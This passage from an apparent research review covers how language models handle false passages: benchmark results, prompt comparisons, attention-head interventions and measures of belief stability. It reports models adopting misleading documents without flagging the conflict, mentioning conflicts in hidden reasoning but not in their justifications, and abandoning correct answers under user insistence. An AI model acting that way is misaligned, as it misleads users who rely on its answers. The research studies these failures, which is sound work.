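| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 → 86.8% | 82.9 → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 → 91.6% | 84.2 → 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 → 74.8% | 92.3 → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9 → 87.0% | 85.8 → 64.2% |

Verify made every model worse with both kinds of passage. With false passages, GPT-5.1 switched to the false answer on 599 questions, 552 of which it had answered correctly under Baseline. Its rate of false answers rose by 37.3 percentage points on known items and 13.9 points on unknown ones. With true passages, most of the lost correct answers became abstentions.

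The two failures sometimes occurred on the same question. For example, one question asked which caucus the politicians Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar tried to form in April 2021. Under Verify, o4-mini abstained when the passage gave the true name, America First Caucus, but accepted the false name, Freedom First Caucus. GPT-5.1 failed in both ways on 186 of the 958 questions it had answered correctly with both passages under Baseline. The false passages may have stated their answers more plainly than the true ones. Automated checks confirmed that each passage contained the right words, but Lai and Huang report no human review of whether the passages supported their answers.

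FutureBench's scoring does not always match the Verify instruction. A model that judges a false passage coherent and gives the passage's answer has largely followed the prompt, but FutureBench counts this as an error. A model that recognises the passage as false should abstain, yet FutureBench marks it correct if it breaks the instruction and gives the true answer from memory. The increase in false answers is therefore partly an effect of the instruction itself, which makes it a weaker measure of the models' ability to check evidence.

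### Checking and priority

Verify combines a request to check the passage with a rule that gives the passage priority. To separate the two, Lai and Huang added a prompt called "Passage-first", which gives the passage priority without asking for a check, and one called "Soft", which asks the model to weigh both sources but favour its own knowledge. They compared the prompts on the 902 most recent questions, with these rates of false answers:

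| Prompt | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 90.7% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 82.3% |
| Passage-first | 97.0% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Verify | 92.2% | 79.2% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Soft | 94.6% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 69.0% |

The change from Baseline to Passage-first estimates the effect of priority, and the change from Passage-first to Verify estimates the effect of the check. Priority produced an increase in all five models, and the check produced a decrease in all five. For o4-mini, priority added 15.1 points and the check removed 1.8, so Verify ended well above Baseline. For Llama, priority added 6.0 points and the check removed 17.5, so Verify ended below Baseline.

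The prompts differ in other ways too, so the separation is incomplete. Passage-first lets the model fall back on its own knowledge when the passage is inadequate, while Verify tells it to abstain. Two other checking prompts also raised o4-mini's rate above Baseline, to 89.5% and 93.0%, although both let it answer from memory if the passage seemed unreliable. Asking for a check may therefore make this model rely more on a fluent passage, even without a strict priority rule. Lai and Huang ran the four-prompt comparison only on recent events, so it does not separate the causes of the damage on older ones.

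Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to give priority to its own knowledge. On the older events, this prompt recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under Verify, and accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of Baseline for every model. But the questions are mostly about fixed past events. Telling a model to rely on its memory could do more harm when a fact has changed since training, such as who the current football champions are.

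### Why recent events gave different results

The other 1,802 questions come from events between November 2024 and April 2026, after the models' cutoffs. Without a passage, the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of them correctly, so there were few correct answers for Verify to replace with false ones. Verify increased the rate of false answers only for o4-mini, from 80.5% to 94.2%. The rate barely changed for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and it fell for the other three models.

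Those three models mostly achieved this by abstaining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving a false answer under Verify in 247 cases, abstaining in 243 and giving the true answer in four. Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 71.6% to 56.0%. In most of these cases the passage contradicted no correct stored answer, and a model has little basis for rejecting a plausible report of an unfamiliar event. High rates of false answers on recent events therefore mainly show that the models accept unfamiliar claims.

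The dates also provide a way to renew the benchmark. Once a later model's training data extend beyond April 2026, the questions that are recent now will count as older ones for that model. Lai and Huang recommend rerunning the fixed questions with the same passages, repeating the test without a passage, and reporting newly added events separately. They plan to release the passages, but later models could then learn the false answers in training.

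### How often models report a conflict

FutureBench cannot measure whether a model reports a conflict, because its prompts tell the model to output only the final answer. In a small follow-up, Lai and Huang asked o4-mini to explain its answers to 31 recent questions where Verify had changed its answer from correct to false. It gave the false answer again in 27 cases, and its explanations did not mention the earlier correct answer or any conflict.

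Luo and colleagues mainly studied whether models disclose the conflict. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, using only questions that all five reliably answered correctly without a passage. An abstention or wrong answer is therefore unlikely to mean the model lacked the fact.

Their first experiment compared their own questions on psychology, economics and health with items from ConflictQA and FaithEval. For each question, the models read a false passage, wrote a two-to-four-sentence justification and chose an option. They usually chose the passage's answer, except on FaithEval. Only about a third of the justifications pointed out the conflict. Models were least likely to report it on the psychology questions, where the passages misled them most often.

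Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. Chat services often hide the reasoning, so users may not learn of the conflict. Claude mentioned it more often in its justifications. Every model was more likely to keep its stored answer when its justification mentioned the conflict. This does not show that detecting a conflict causes a model to keep its answer, since a model that is about to reject the passage has to explain why.

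Telling a model to report conflicts helps only partly. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B two documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any disagreement first. It mentioned the disagreement in 35.3% of 1,500 responses and left it unresolved in 22.4%. In one case, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model simply answered 1989. The model is very small, so these rates may not apply to larger ones.

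### False documents in realistic tasks

In their second experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the models to use a false document in a piece of writing. In one question, a man with a stab wound to the chest needs fluid drained from around his heart, but the false document recommends draining the space around the lungs. The request is either to expand personal study notes (low stakes) or to update an emergency department's trauma protocol (high stakes). The document appears as a social media post, an encyclopaedia-style article or a formal paper.

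A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, recorded whether each response carried out the request, pointed out the conflict and corrected the false claim. The researchers expected a risk-sensitive model to comply less and report more when the stakes were higher, the document looked more credible or the subject was more dangerous. No model fully met this expectation:

- **Stakes.** Only Claude and GPT-5.4 complied less often with high-stakes requests. Higher stakes hardly changed how often models reported the conflict.
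- **Document style.** Claude complied less as the document became more formal and detailed, while the other models changed little. With formal documents, the models also made it less clear which claims came from the document.
- **Strategy.** Claude refused high-stakes requests most often. GPT-5.4 complied more often and corrected the false claim more than any other model.

Plausibility had a stronger association with the results. From the least to the most plausible documents, compliance rose from about 80% to nearly 100%, and reported conflicts fell from nearly 100% to about 25%. But the same five models rated the documents' plausibility, and the top rating means that the content agrees with established knowledge. A model that accepts a document's content has no conflict to report, so part of the association comes from how plausibility was measured. The pattern is still dangerous, because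 users are also least likely to notice errors in the most plausible documents.

### Is reporting the conflict the right standard?

Luo and colleagues start with a user who unknowingly supplies a false document. This user is clearly better off if the model reports the conflict, because they then have a reason to check the claim before it reaches a patient. The report is useful even if the model goes on to follow the document.

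Their expectation that models should comply less as risk rises is harder to defend. They count a response as compliant if it produces the requested text, even if it corrects the error. So a response that gives the right procedure in a trauma protocol and notes the change would count as less cautious than a refusal, although the hospital would probably prefer the corrected protocol. It is also debatable whether a formal document deserves more suspicion. A false formal document may do more harm, but a paper with citations is normally better evidence than a social media post.

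The study also leaves out cases where the document is right and the model is wrong. Its control documents support the true answer, which the models had already shown they knew, so the study cannot measure how often a model would object to a correct update. This matters because outdated information was much more common than misinformation in the search results that Cattan and colleagues examined. A model with outdated knowledge could reasonably report that a new document differs from what it learned, but it would introduce an error if it tried to correct the document.

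How a model should report a conflict depends on why the answers disagree. Listing both answers neutrally suits a dispute between experts, but it would make a wrong treatment for a stab wound look like a reasonable option. Cattan and colleagues defined an appropriate response for each type of conflict between search results and found that models often failed to give it. The models' responses improved substantially when they were told the type of conflict, but in ordinary use a model has to identify the type itself.

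## How stored and supplied answers compete inside the network

A conflict test records which answer a model gives, but not how the network arrived at it. When the weights are public, researchers can also record and change the intermediate steps of the calculation. Most of this work uses fairly small models and one-sentence conflicts, such as a statement that Rome is the capital of France, followed by a question about France's capital.

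### From the prompt to the final token

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state, which the layers update in turn. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information into a token's state from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the state:

*x*_ℓ = *x*_{ℓ−1} + *a*_ℓ + *m*_ℓ

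Here *x*_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, *a*_ℓ is the combined output of the attention heads and *m*_ℓ is the output of the feed-forward block. The last token's state after the final layer gives the scores for the next token.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the example about France through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 heads each. They describe three stages:

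1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information to the tokens for the subject (France) and the supplied answer (Rome).
2. **Passing on the question.** Attention heads carry the question to the last token, first the relation (capital of) and then the subject.
3. **Extraction.** In the second half of the network, some heads copy "Rome" to the last token, while others retrieve "Paris" from the state of the word "France".

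Much of the information about Paris comes from "France" in the false sentence, and some comes from the question. This makes sense because the model processes text from left to right, so it computes the state of the first "France" without access to the false answer, "Rome".

### Attributing an answer to a component

Researchers use three main methods to find out which components produce an answer.

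**Reading out a state.** The network's last step turns the final state into token scores. Applying the same step to an earlier state shows which answer the network would give if it stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues did this for 31 models and found that the scores of the stored and supplied answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Because the outputs add up, the method also works for a single head:

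contribution = *o* · (*u*_stored − *u*_supplied)

Here *o* is what the head adds to the last token's state, and each *u* is the list of numbers the network uses to score one of the answers. A positive result means the head favours the stored answer. However, a readout cannot show whether later layers use what the head adds.

An experimenter can switch off a component by setting its output to zero, or block the attention between two tokens, and measure how the answer's probability changes. When GPT-2 XL would otherwise have answered Paris, blocking the last token's attention to "Rome" made Paris more probable, while blocking its attention to "France" in the false sentence made Paris less probable. This is causal evidence, but a zero may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, so some of the effect may come from general damage to the network.

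**Copying activity from another run.** Jin and colleagues also ran the prompt with a placeholder instead of "Rome" and saved each head's output. They then repeated the original run, replacing one head's output with the saved version and keeping the other heads at their original values. If this reduces Rome's lead over Paris, the head carried information about Rome. The result depends on what the second prompt changes.

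### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) introduced the world-capitals test, which Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated, in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. Yu and colleagues measured the contribution of each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia 1.4B and found one in layer 15 that consistently favoured the stored answer. Multiplying that head's output by −0.7, which reverses its effect, raised the share of supplied answers from 26% to 86.2% across 62,992 prompts and lowered the share of stored answers from 43% to 4%.

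The intervention raised supplied answers by 60 points but lowered stored answers by only 39, so about 21 points of the gain must have come from prompts where the model had originally given neither answer. Promoting stored answers was much harder, and the best setting raised them only to about 50%.

Before the intervention, the model kept its stored answer more often for countries that were common in its training data. Reversing the head removed this pattern, which suggests that the effect of frequency depends partly on this head. But the model gave so few stored answers after the reversal that any remaining pattern would have been hard to detect.

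The same adjustment failed on CounterFact, a dataset that covers many kinds of fact. Stored and supplied answers both became less frequent, and invalid answers increased. Yu and colleagues examined the head's weights and found that it mainly promotes words related to geography, so it may specialise in places rather than stored facts generally.

Jin and colleagues divided the influential heads into "memory heads", which promote the stored answer, and "context heads", which promote the supplied one. They used the copying method to rank the heads in eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, then switched off up to 15% of them. On questions about capitals that the models could answer without a passage, this produced the following average rates:

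| Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More stored answers | 49.7% | 93.7% |
| More supplied answers | 50.3% | 88.8% |

Attention heads chosen using questions about capitals also affected answers about languages, countries and continents, but less reliably. In one test, switching off context heads in Llama 2 13B cut supplied answers about continents from 93.3% to 45.4%, but stored answers rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%. More than 40% of the answers then matched neither source, so suppressing the supplied answer does not guarantee that the model will give the stored one.

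The method also improved answers to ordinary questions with retrieved passages, but by less. Jin and colleagues report an average gain of 6.2 points across three models, but their table shows that this figure combines the method with an instruction to use the passage. Switching off heads alone gained 4.8 points, and the instruction alone gained 2.4. They did not test whether switching off these heads harmed the models' other abilities.

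### Heads that change roles

If the division between memory heads and context heads is fixed, each head must keep its role when the conflict changes. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* tests this with ParaConflict, a dataset of facts about capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, and company headquarters and founders. Each fact is presented with no conflict, with one false sentence, or with a coherent passage that elaborates on the same false claim.

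The researchers switched off individual heads in Gemma 2B on the questions about capitals. These are the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the supplied answer after one false sentence:

| Head switched off | Supplied answer, one false sentence | Supplied answer, coherent passage | Stored answer, one false sentence | Stored answer, coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
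| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

After one false sentence, all four heads supported the stored answer, since removing any of them made it less probable. After the coherent passage, two of them supported the supplied answer instead. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although Jin and colleagues would call a head that supports the stored answer a memory head.)

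The paper also reports the effect of removing whole layers. Without a conflict, removing almost any layer made the stored answer less probable, but after a coherent passage it made the stored answer more probable. This is weaker evidence of changing roles, because the stored answer had an average probability of only 0.03 after a coherent passage, so it could hardly fall further, and general damage to the network could raise it.

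Switching off more heads at once did not always work better. Switching off the best head raised the stored answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

The researchers show how this can happen in a theoretical model with two layers and one head in each. The head in the second layer performs two tasks. It can copy a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, or recall the fact linked to a subject. In a conflict, the model gives the stored answer if

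exp(*C*₂) · *C*₄ > exp(*C*₁) · *C*₃

*C*₂ sets how strongly the head attends to the subject, and *C*₄ sets how strongly it then promotes the stored fact. *C*₁ and *C*₃ do the same for the word to be copied. If copying dominates, both heads look like context heads. But removing the first head disables copying, and the second then recalls the stored fact, so removing both also loses the stored answer. The proof that training can produce a head that does both relies on strong simplifications, so it shows that shared heads are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

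There is also some evidence from a real model that recalling a fact and using the prompt share attention heads. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads in GPT-2 small that carry a country's name to the last token when the model recalls that country's capital. One of them is also active in tasks that rely only on the prompt.

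To avoid interference between interventions, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* proposes a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It selects heads that help the desired answer in all three versions of the prompt, using only four examples about capitals. It saves their outputs in a first run, then adds scaled copies to the same heads in a second. The table shows how often the models gave the true answer after a coherent false passage, averaged over the six kinds of fact:

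| Model | No intervention | Jin and colleagues' method | Selected heads, one run | Selected heads, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.2% | 42.4% | 52.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 54.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4% | 39.2% | 73.7% | 84.7% |

The success of JuICE also limits what we can conclude from heads whose effects change. Five or ten heads chosen using facts about capitals also worked for sports and company founders, so some heads do have a fairly steady effect. A single type of conflict is not enough to establish a head's role.

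JuICE was less effective at making models follow a passage in question answering. On passages with substituted names, Llama 3 8B gave the supplied answer 18.5% of the time without JuICE and 35.3% with it. Context-aware decoding, which doesn't require finding any attention heads, did about as well (34.7%).

### A single direction for choosing a source

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) fine-tunes models to answer from either the context or their own knowledge, as instructed. In each model, it then finds a single direction in one layer's internal state that encodes which source the model follows. Moving the state along this direction changes how much the model relies on the context, and this also works in models from the same family that were not fine-tuned this way.

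Models also did better on the task when their states for the two kinds of answer were further apart along this direction. This makes it more likely that the models themselves use the direction, rather than it just being a convenient place to intervene. But the search began with models trained to follow an instruction about sources, so the direction may represent that instruction. A model given a false passage without such an instruction may resolve the conflict differently.

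A single direction is compatible with heads that change roles, because different heads could respond to the same signal in different prompts. These experiments do not test that possibility.

### When the question contains an image

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied seven models that accept both text and images. Each prompt had a false statement in text, followed by a question about a celebrity, building or artwork. The question either named the subject or showed a picture of it. The researchers kept only subjects that the model could identify and facts that it could recall without a conflict. These are some of the rates of stored answers:

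| Model | Fact | Name in the question | Image in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Country of a building | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Country of a building | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | Artist | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | Artist | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Artist | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Artist | 37.4% | 84.7% |

Images often led to more stored answers. However, they made little difference for birth years in any of the models, and Gemma 3 27B showed no large increase for any kind of fact.

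To look for the cause, Paraselli and colleagues tested the smallest model from each family on the kinds of fact with the largest gaps. They first switched off feed-forward blocks at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. Switching off early-to-middle blocks moved the models well towards the supplied answer when the subject was given as an image, but made much less difference when it was given as a name.

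The researchers then stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. With names, the models shifted strongly towards the stored answer, but most of this shift disappeared when the researchers restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run. This suggests that the false statement normally weakens the recall of stored facts in the feed-forward blocks. With images, blocking attention had little effect.

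Paraselli and colleagues argue that the network takes longer to identify a subject from an image than from a name, so the statement has its effect too late. To test this, they took the image's state from a late layer and inserted it into the first layer of another run. The rate of stored answers then fell nearly to the rate with names. This supports their explanation, but if the network has not yet identified the subject in the early layers, it is unclear how those layers can already recall facts about it.

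These results also place part of the competition earlier than Jin and colleagues did. They found that the two answers competed at the last token in GPT-2 XL, whereas here the false statement had already affected recall at the subject's tokens. Both findings could be true, because recall first adds facts to the subject's state and then extracts the answer, and a false statement could interfere with either step.

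Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap. In Ministral, stored answers fell by about 29 points with both names and images, leaving the gap at about 30 points. Replacing the subject's name in the false statement with the question's image reduced stored answers, but a different image of the subject reduced them less. The models apparently needed the statement to present the subject in much the same way as the question did. If so, they might also keep giving stored answers when a passage refers to the subject by an unfamiliar nickname, which researchers could test with text alone.

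### What the mechanisms explain about behaviour

Xie and colleagues found that models keep their stored answers more often when the prompt contains evidence on both sides, and the internal evidence helps explain why. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one true and one false statement, it chose the stored answer 97.6% of the time. The last token copied that answer from the true statement and no longer retrieved it from the subject. Stored knowledge still seems to have influenced which answer the model copied, but the true statement came first in the template, so its position may have mattered too.

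In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, Qwen3 14B read a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London". It usually gave the true capital when asked to complete the sentence "The capital of Poland is", but never when asked a direct question. This is hard to explain by simple copying, because the unfinished sentence repeats the start of the false statement and should encourage a copying mechanism to add "London". The position of the false statement also mattered. With about 100 words of irrelevant text in the prompt, Pythia 2.8B preferred the supplied answer 92.5% of the time when that text separated the statement from the question, but only 40.7% of the time when the statement came immediately before the question. Fouilhé and colleagues note that this, too, is hard to reconcile with simple copying.

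Interventions have passed only a limited test of rewording. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* applied the same JuICE settings to prompts with openings such as "According to the textbook" or "As we all know". Accuracy after a conflict was 3 to 14 points lower than with the standard prompts but far above the models' normal accuracy. In the one-sentence conflicts, the false statement and the question always received the same new opening, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user words the question differently from the passage. A more direct experiment would take two wordings that lead to opposite answers and copy the activity of individual heads from one run to the other.

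It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the largest models. Yu and colleagues studied the heads of models with up to 2.8 billion weights, Jin and colleagues went up to 13 billion, and the detailed image experiments stopped at 12 billion. Even within the same family, a larger model can respond quite differently, as Gemma 3 27B does. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on models such as GPT-5.5 because they have no access to the internal states. Models that reason at length before answering may also settle a conflict over hundreds of tokens, while most of these experiments examine the prediction of a single token.

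## What stable and unstable answers show about belief

So far, "belief" has been a working term for a model's tendency to give a certain answer. Most philosophical accounts of belief require more than that, and what a stable or unstable answer can show depends on how much more a given account requires.

### What belief would require

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's undemanding account of belief as a state that carries information and is separate from any motive. Dennett argued that people might as well say a raccoon has beliefs, because they predict its behaviour using the ordinary logic of belief. Hase and colleagues make the same argument for language models.

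Hase and colleagues add conditions from the philosophers Newen and Starzak. A system with beliefs should be able to combine them with each other and with its motives, respond to new information, categorise new beliefs, and show some logical consistency. All of these conditions come in degrees. Hase and colleagues warn that a strict standard would also exclude many things people sincerely say they believe.

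Some of these conditions are easy to test. A model that accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "Vipers are vertebrates" and "A viper has a brain". If a researcher edits the weights to change the first answer, the model's answer to the paraphrase should change too, but its answer to "A viper is venomous" should not. Hase and colleagues tested models with about 100 million weights. Consistency across paraphrases was below 70%, and editing one answer often changed unrelated ones. Answers that were already wrong were the most likely to change. The team concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, but the models were tiny by current standards.

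Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that behaviour is thin evidence in the case of a language model. An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them bet a dollar on one, but a model cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. They also note that models do little except produce text, which has become less true as models have begun to operate software. In return, researchers can inspect and alter every step of a model's calculation. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker that separates sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. They set four requirements for it, which can also be met to a greater or lesser degree:

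| Requirement | What it asks of the marker | What answers alone can show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It matches the truth where the model is well informed | Whether the answers are correct |
| Coherence | It doesn't mark a sentence and its negation as both true | Whether answers to related questions fit together |
| Uniformity | The same marker works for geography, medicine and other subjects | Very little |
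| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Very little |

Testing paraphrases covers only a small part of coherence.

The reasons for treating a tendency to answer as a belief are mainly practical. Doing so helps to predict what a model will do next, and the tendency is often all that outsiders can measure. Some sceptics object that a model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they track the truth in some areas as a by-product, and tracking the truth could likewise help a network predict text. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model meets their requirements.

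One argument against treating a stable answer as a belief is that the stability can have causes unrelated to the fact in question. BERT, for example, favoured common answers whatever the subject was. A model instructed to answer only from a passage is performing a task, so its answer is poor evidence of what it takes to be true. If a model answers Graz to three wordings of a question and Linz to a fourth, its behaviour doesn't show which answer, if either, it believes.

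### Is a stable answer likely to be correct?

*Is This Your Final Answer?* compares four signals that might predict whether an answer is correct. One is the confidence that the model states. Two others are agreement among repeated samples of the same prompt and agreement across paraphrases. The last, C3 (cross-contextual consistency), keeps the question as it is and adds a neutral sentence before it. For example, a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 might follow a remark that artists can release EPs at any point in their careers. The researchers sampled 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and computed

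C3 = 1 − *D*(answers without the sentences, answers with them)

where *D* is the distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

They judged each signal mainly by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. These are averages over 16 models:

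| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Paraphrases | Repeated samples | Neutral sentences (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.490 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.496 | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| MMLU high school statistics | 0.496 | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.597 |

Stable answers were more likely to be correct than unstable ones, though only barely for statistics. But agreement across paraphrases predicted correctness slightly less well than agreement across repeats of the same question, including on the study's mathematics and coding benchmarks. The researchers suggest this is because paraphrases written by a language model sometimes change the question's meaning. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing faulty paraphrases. The gap between the two methods on SimpleQA is also only 0.019, and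 they give no margin of error for it.

AUROC does not depend on how many answers are correct, so a model can have a good score and still give many stable wrong answers. Suppose that 80% of a model's correct answers and 25% of its wrong ones stay the same under every paraphrase. The AUROC is then 0.775, almost the same as the paraphrase score for SimpleQA. If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly, 93% of its stable answers will be correct, but only 36% will be if it answers 15% of the questions correctly.

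SimpleQA was closer to the second case. The 16 models seem to have answered only about 15% of its questions correctly, judging by another score in the study. Agreement also overstated accuracy. When the researchers grouped answers by their paraphrase score, the average gap between that score and the share of correct answers was 41 points, compared with 17 points for C3.

An error is stable when its cause doesn't depend on how the question is worded. A model that learned a popular myth will repeat it however the question is phrased, and a model that wrongly infers a birthplace from a person's surname will keep giving the same answer. To find such errors, the C3 researchers averaged accuracy and C3 over all 16 models for each question, and labelled a question "biased" if it had below-median accuracy but above-median stability. The statistics questions included a significant cluster of these,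 which suggests that the models shared some misconceptions.

C3 predicted correctness better in the larger Llama and Mistral models than in the smaller ones. This fits the earlier finding that the most consistent small models were often the least accurate. C3's advantage over paraphrasing depends on the added sentences being neutral. The researchers checked this on the statistics questions and found that the sentences did not change overall accuracy, but individual sentences on other benchmarks could still contain hints.

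### Is a stable answer connected to related knowledge?

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether a model's answer is harder to change when the model also knows related facts. For example, a person who knows where a company is based usually knows something about the city too. In a pilot study, they selected 995 questions that Qwen3 30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that name.

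Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB), combines the answer to a question with answers about related facts:

NCB = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p_m*)^(1/*m*)

*p* is the share of samples that answer the main question correctly, and the other terms are the corresponding shares for *m* neighbouring questions. Suppose a model always correctly places Varnholt Optics in Graz. When asked about Graz, it names the country correctly every time, the river 90% of the time and the university 40% of the time. Its NCB is 0.71. Taken literally, the formula gives a score of zero if the model gets any one neighbouring question wrong every time, however well it does on the others.

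The team built 2,000 questions, each with about eight neighbouring facts on average, and tested four models. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly every time, then compared the 35% with the highest NCB scores with the 35% with the lowest. In the "peer" tests, other speakers gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the wrong person or thing. In the "source" tests, the misleading material came from sources of varying authority. Accuracy, which leaves out refusals, started at 99.4% or higher in every group and fell to these levels:

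| Model | Peers: low NCB | Peers: high NCB | Sources: low NCB | Sources: high NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

Answers with well-known neighbours were 8 to 12 points more accurate under pressure. Repeatedly sampling the main question could not have revealed this difference, because both groups scored almost perfectly. However, even the answers with well-known neighbours lost 11 to 19 points. Accuracy also fell much less than in the pilot study, so 33.8% is not typical.

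The comparison does not show that knowing the neighbouring facts protects an answer. A famous subject appears often in training text, which could strengthen both the answer and the related knowledge. A training experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to testing the cause. They taught Qwen2.5 32B 100 facts that it had not known, using three methods:

| Training method | Accuracy without interference | Average accuracy under interference |
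|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of the fact | 92.4% | 30.9% |
| Questions based on supporting evidence | 85.4% | 33.4% |
| Keeping the answer unchanged across added contexts | 93.0% | 60.6% |

Only the last method, which directly trained the model to give the same answer whatever text came first, greatly improved resistance. Some of that text was about related facts, and some was general background. Supporting evidence alone made little difference. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a new answer harder to change, but it gives little reason to think that a richer network of knowledge is the cause.

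Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for connections between beliefs inside the network. Their measure adapts an idea from formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. On this view, a stable belief should remain probable when the believer also assumes any other statement that they do not reject. The score for a belief *P* is the share of such statements *x* that pass this test:

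γ(*P*) = (number of statements *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of statements *x*)

The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of any statement that counts as one of the model's beliefs. If the model does not reject 200 other statements, and the probability of *P* stays above *t* with 176 of them, γ is 176/200, or 0.88.

Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities by training a probe, a small separate program that uses a model's internal state to classify a sentence as true, false or neither. They applied a similar probe to sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*". Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, typical scores were 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. For a typical model, a belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in its score.

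They also tested whether the score predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs that had similar probabilities but different scores, then challenging the model's judgement of each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical differences were only 0.011 to 0.026 on a probability scale, and just 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero. The measure of movement counts both rises and falls in the model's support for its first judgement. The score therefore seems to predict how easily answers move, but the effect is small.

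It is less clear that the score measures connections between beliefs. Most statements in the test are unrelated. A statement about where Surat is should not change a model's answer about where Oslo is, so a belief with no links to any other should score a perfect 1. When irrelevant statements lower a score, the model or the probe is probably reacting to the added text, which is closer to the instability that C3 measures. Dies and colleagues also found that the size of the scores depends heavily on how they estimate the probabilities, although the ranking of the beliefs is more consistent.

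### Does giving way change a belief?

In a conflict test, a model that switches to the supplied answer could have changed its belief, or the text in front of it could have temporarily overridden a belief that it still holds. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tried to find out what happens after the switch. Their method, Knowledge Answer Divergence (KAD), works in three steps:

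1. The model must answer both the original question and a paraphrase correctly. Llama 3.2 3B passed this entry test on 313 of 1,500 questions.
2. The user contradicts the model, asserts a false answer confidently, insists on it, and finally cites a trusted reference. The test stops as soon as the model adopts the false answer, which Llama did for 300 of the 313 questions.
3. The researchers save the conversation and continue it in several separate ways, so that no continuation affects another.

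Some weakly held answers will still pass, since a model that answers 70% of a question's wordings correctly would pass about half the time.

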